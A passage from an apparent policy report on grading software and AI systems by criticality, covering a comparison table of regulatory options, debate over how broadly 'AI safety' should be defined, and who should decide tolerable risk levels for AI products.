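| Add reach, shared faults and recovery | Grade 4; no change | Grade 3; strict tests and staged releases | Grade 1; little change | Grade 3; staged releases, monitoring for harm and outside review |
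| Basic standard with grades above it | Top grade; no change | At least basic; the developer tests every file it sends out | At least basic; branches learn of known faults | At least basic; the developer can restore the previous version |
| Grade AI models by capability | Critical; no change | No capability grade; no change | No capability grade; no change | A high grade if the model has dangerous abilities; tighter security and filters |

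No single change deals well with all four. The accounting system needs a review of how it is used, or at least a rule about disclosing faults. The update service needs a grade that reflects its reach, although a basic standard requiring staged releases would provide much of the same benefit. The chatbot probably needs separate grades for its reach, its model and its riskier uses.

The changes can be combined. A basic standard could cover all software, stricter rules could apply to dangerous uses such as prosecutions, and assessors could calculate a reach-based grade only for products with millions of users. Experts could then concentrate on fairly few systems. The drawback is complexity, because a chatbot company might have to satisfy several separately written sets of rules.

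### How far "safety" should stretch

The dilution objection also applies to the word "safety". In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) trace how the word's meaning has widened. They borrow the idea of concept creep from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who noticed that words for harm tend to cover more over time. "Bullying", for example, once meant repeated, intentional aggression by a more powerful child, but came to include milder acts and new settings such as the workplace and the internet.

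Fearnley and Habli start from the engineering meaning of safety, which covers only harm to health, property or the environment. They find that in AI the word has come to cover new kinds of harm, such as systemic discrimination and human extinction, as well as milder harm, such as damage to emotional wellbeing.

Developers who consider more kinds of harm may notice how one leads to another. A safety case can also become clearer, because its writers have to name the harms and explain why some matter more than others, rather than assume that everyone knows which harms they mean.

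Widening the meaning of "safety" overloads the field and makes the word vague. Fearnley and Habli quote the philosopher John Tasioulas, who complained that the declaration from the 2023 AI summit had stretched safety to cover "Pretty much all values under the sun". They also quote the journalist Reed Albergotti, who asked readers to imagine the American workplace safety agency also having to prevent discrimination and retain laid-off workers. Researchers now argue over whose concerns belong in the field, and companies can present general improvements in a model as progress on safety. Fearnley and Habli do not say whether the widening is good or bad overall, but they warn that if everything is a safety issue, the concept becomes useless in practice.

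*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) defends a broad meaning of "AI safety" that covers any research aiming to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including work on bias, privacy and misinformation. One of its arguments is that diffuse and catastrophic harms often have the same source. For example, a language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text it learned from. A field that studied only catastrophes would miss such connections and exclude people who could help.

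They also answer the worry that severe risks would lose priority. Under their definition, work on catastrophes would still come first, but only when it would prevent the most harm. This is reasonable as a principle, though it assumes that people can compare very different harms, and HSE found no agreed weights for doing so.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini are defining a field of research, whereas a criticality level sets requirements for a product. Admitting a study of lost sleep to an AI safety conference creates very little extra work, but putting every app that might disrupt sleep in the same class as a pacemaker would create a great deal. One can therefore consistently want a broad research field and a narrow top criticality level. Diffuse harms could still have their own measures and limits, as long as someone is responsible for them.

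### Who should decide what is tolerable

Every grading scheme needs someone to decide how much risk is acceptable. For the most capable AI, companies largely decide this themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's rule that its precautions are adequate if they reduce the added likelihood of severe harm to "an acceptable level". The company also decides what that level is. Khlaaf and West argue that companies have been able to set their own levels because society has never agreed on tolerable risks for AI.

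Companies know their systems best and can revise a threshold faster than a legislature can. But they profit from releasing a system while other people bear much of the risk. Postmasters could not choose a different accounting system, and the victims of a weapon built with a chatbot's help may never have used a chatbot. The Special Competitive Studies Project treats this lack of choice as a reason to score a harm higher.

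A more public process has precedents. Bloomfield and Rushby trace HSE's published approach to tolerable risk back to a public inquiry into nuclear safety. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening on AI openness and safety, favours separate risk thresholds for each sector and tools designed with the communities concerned. But public judgements vary between societies, so a chatbot sold worldwide would face different limits in different countries. Bloomfield and Rushby note, for example, that Americans tolerate gun deaths that many other societies do not.

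It would be sensible for legislatures to set the limits, sector regulators to turn them into targets that developers can test, and developers to provide the evidence. External reviewers should check the criticality grade as well as the evidence. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that reviewers assess criticality for themselves and compare the result with the developer's.

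Legislatures would have to limit the total number of deaths as well as the risk to each person. If a chatbot had a billion users, a limit of one death a year per million users would permit 1,000 deaths a year. Engineers can estimate whether a product stays within that limit, but they have no special authority to decide that 1,000 deaths are acceptable.
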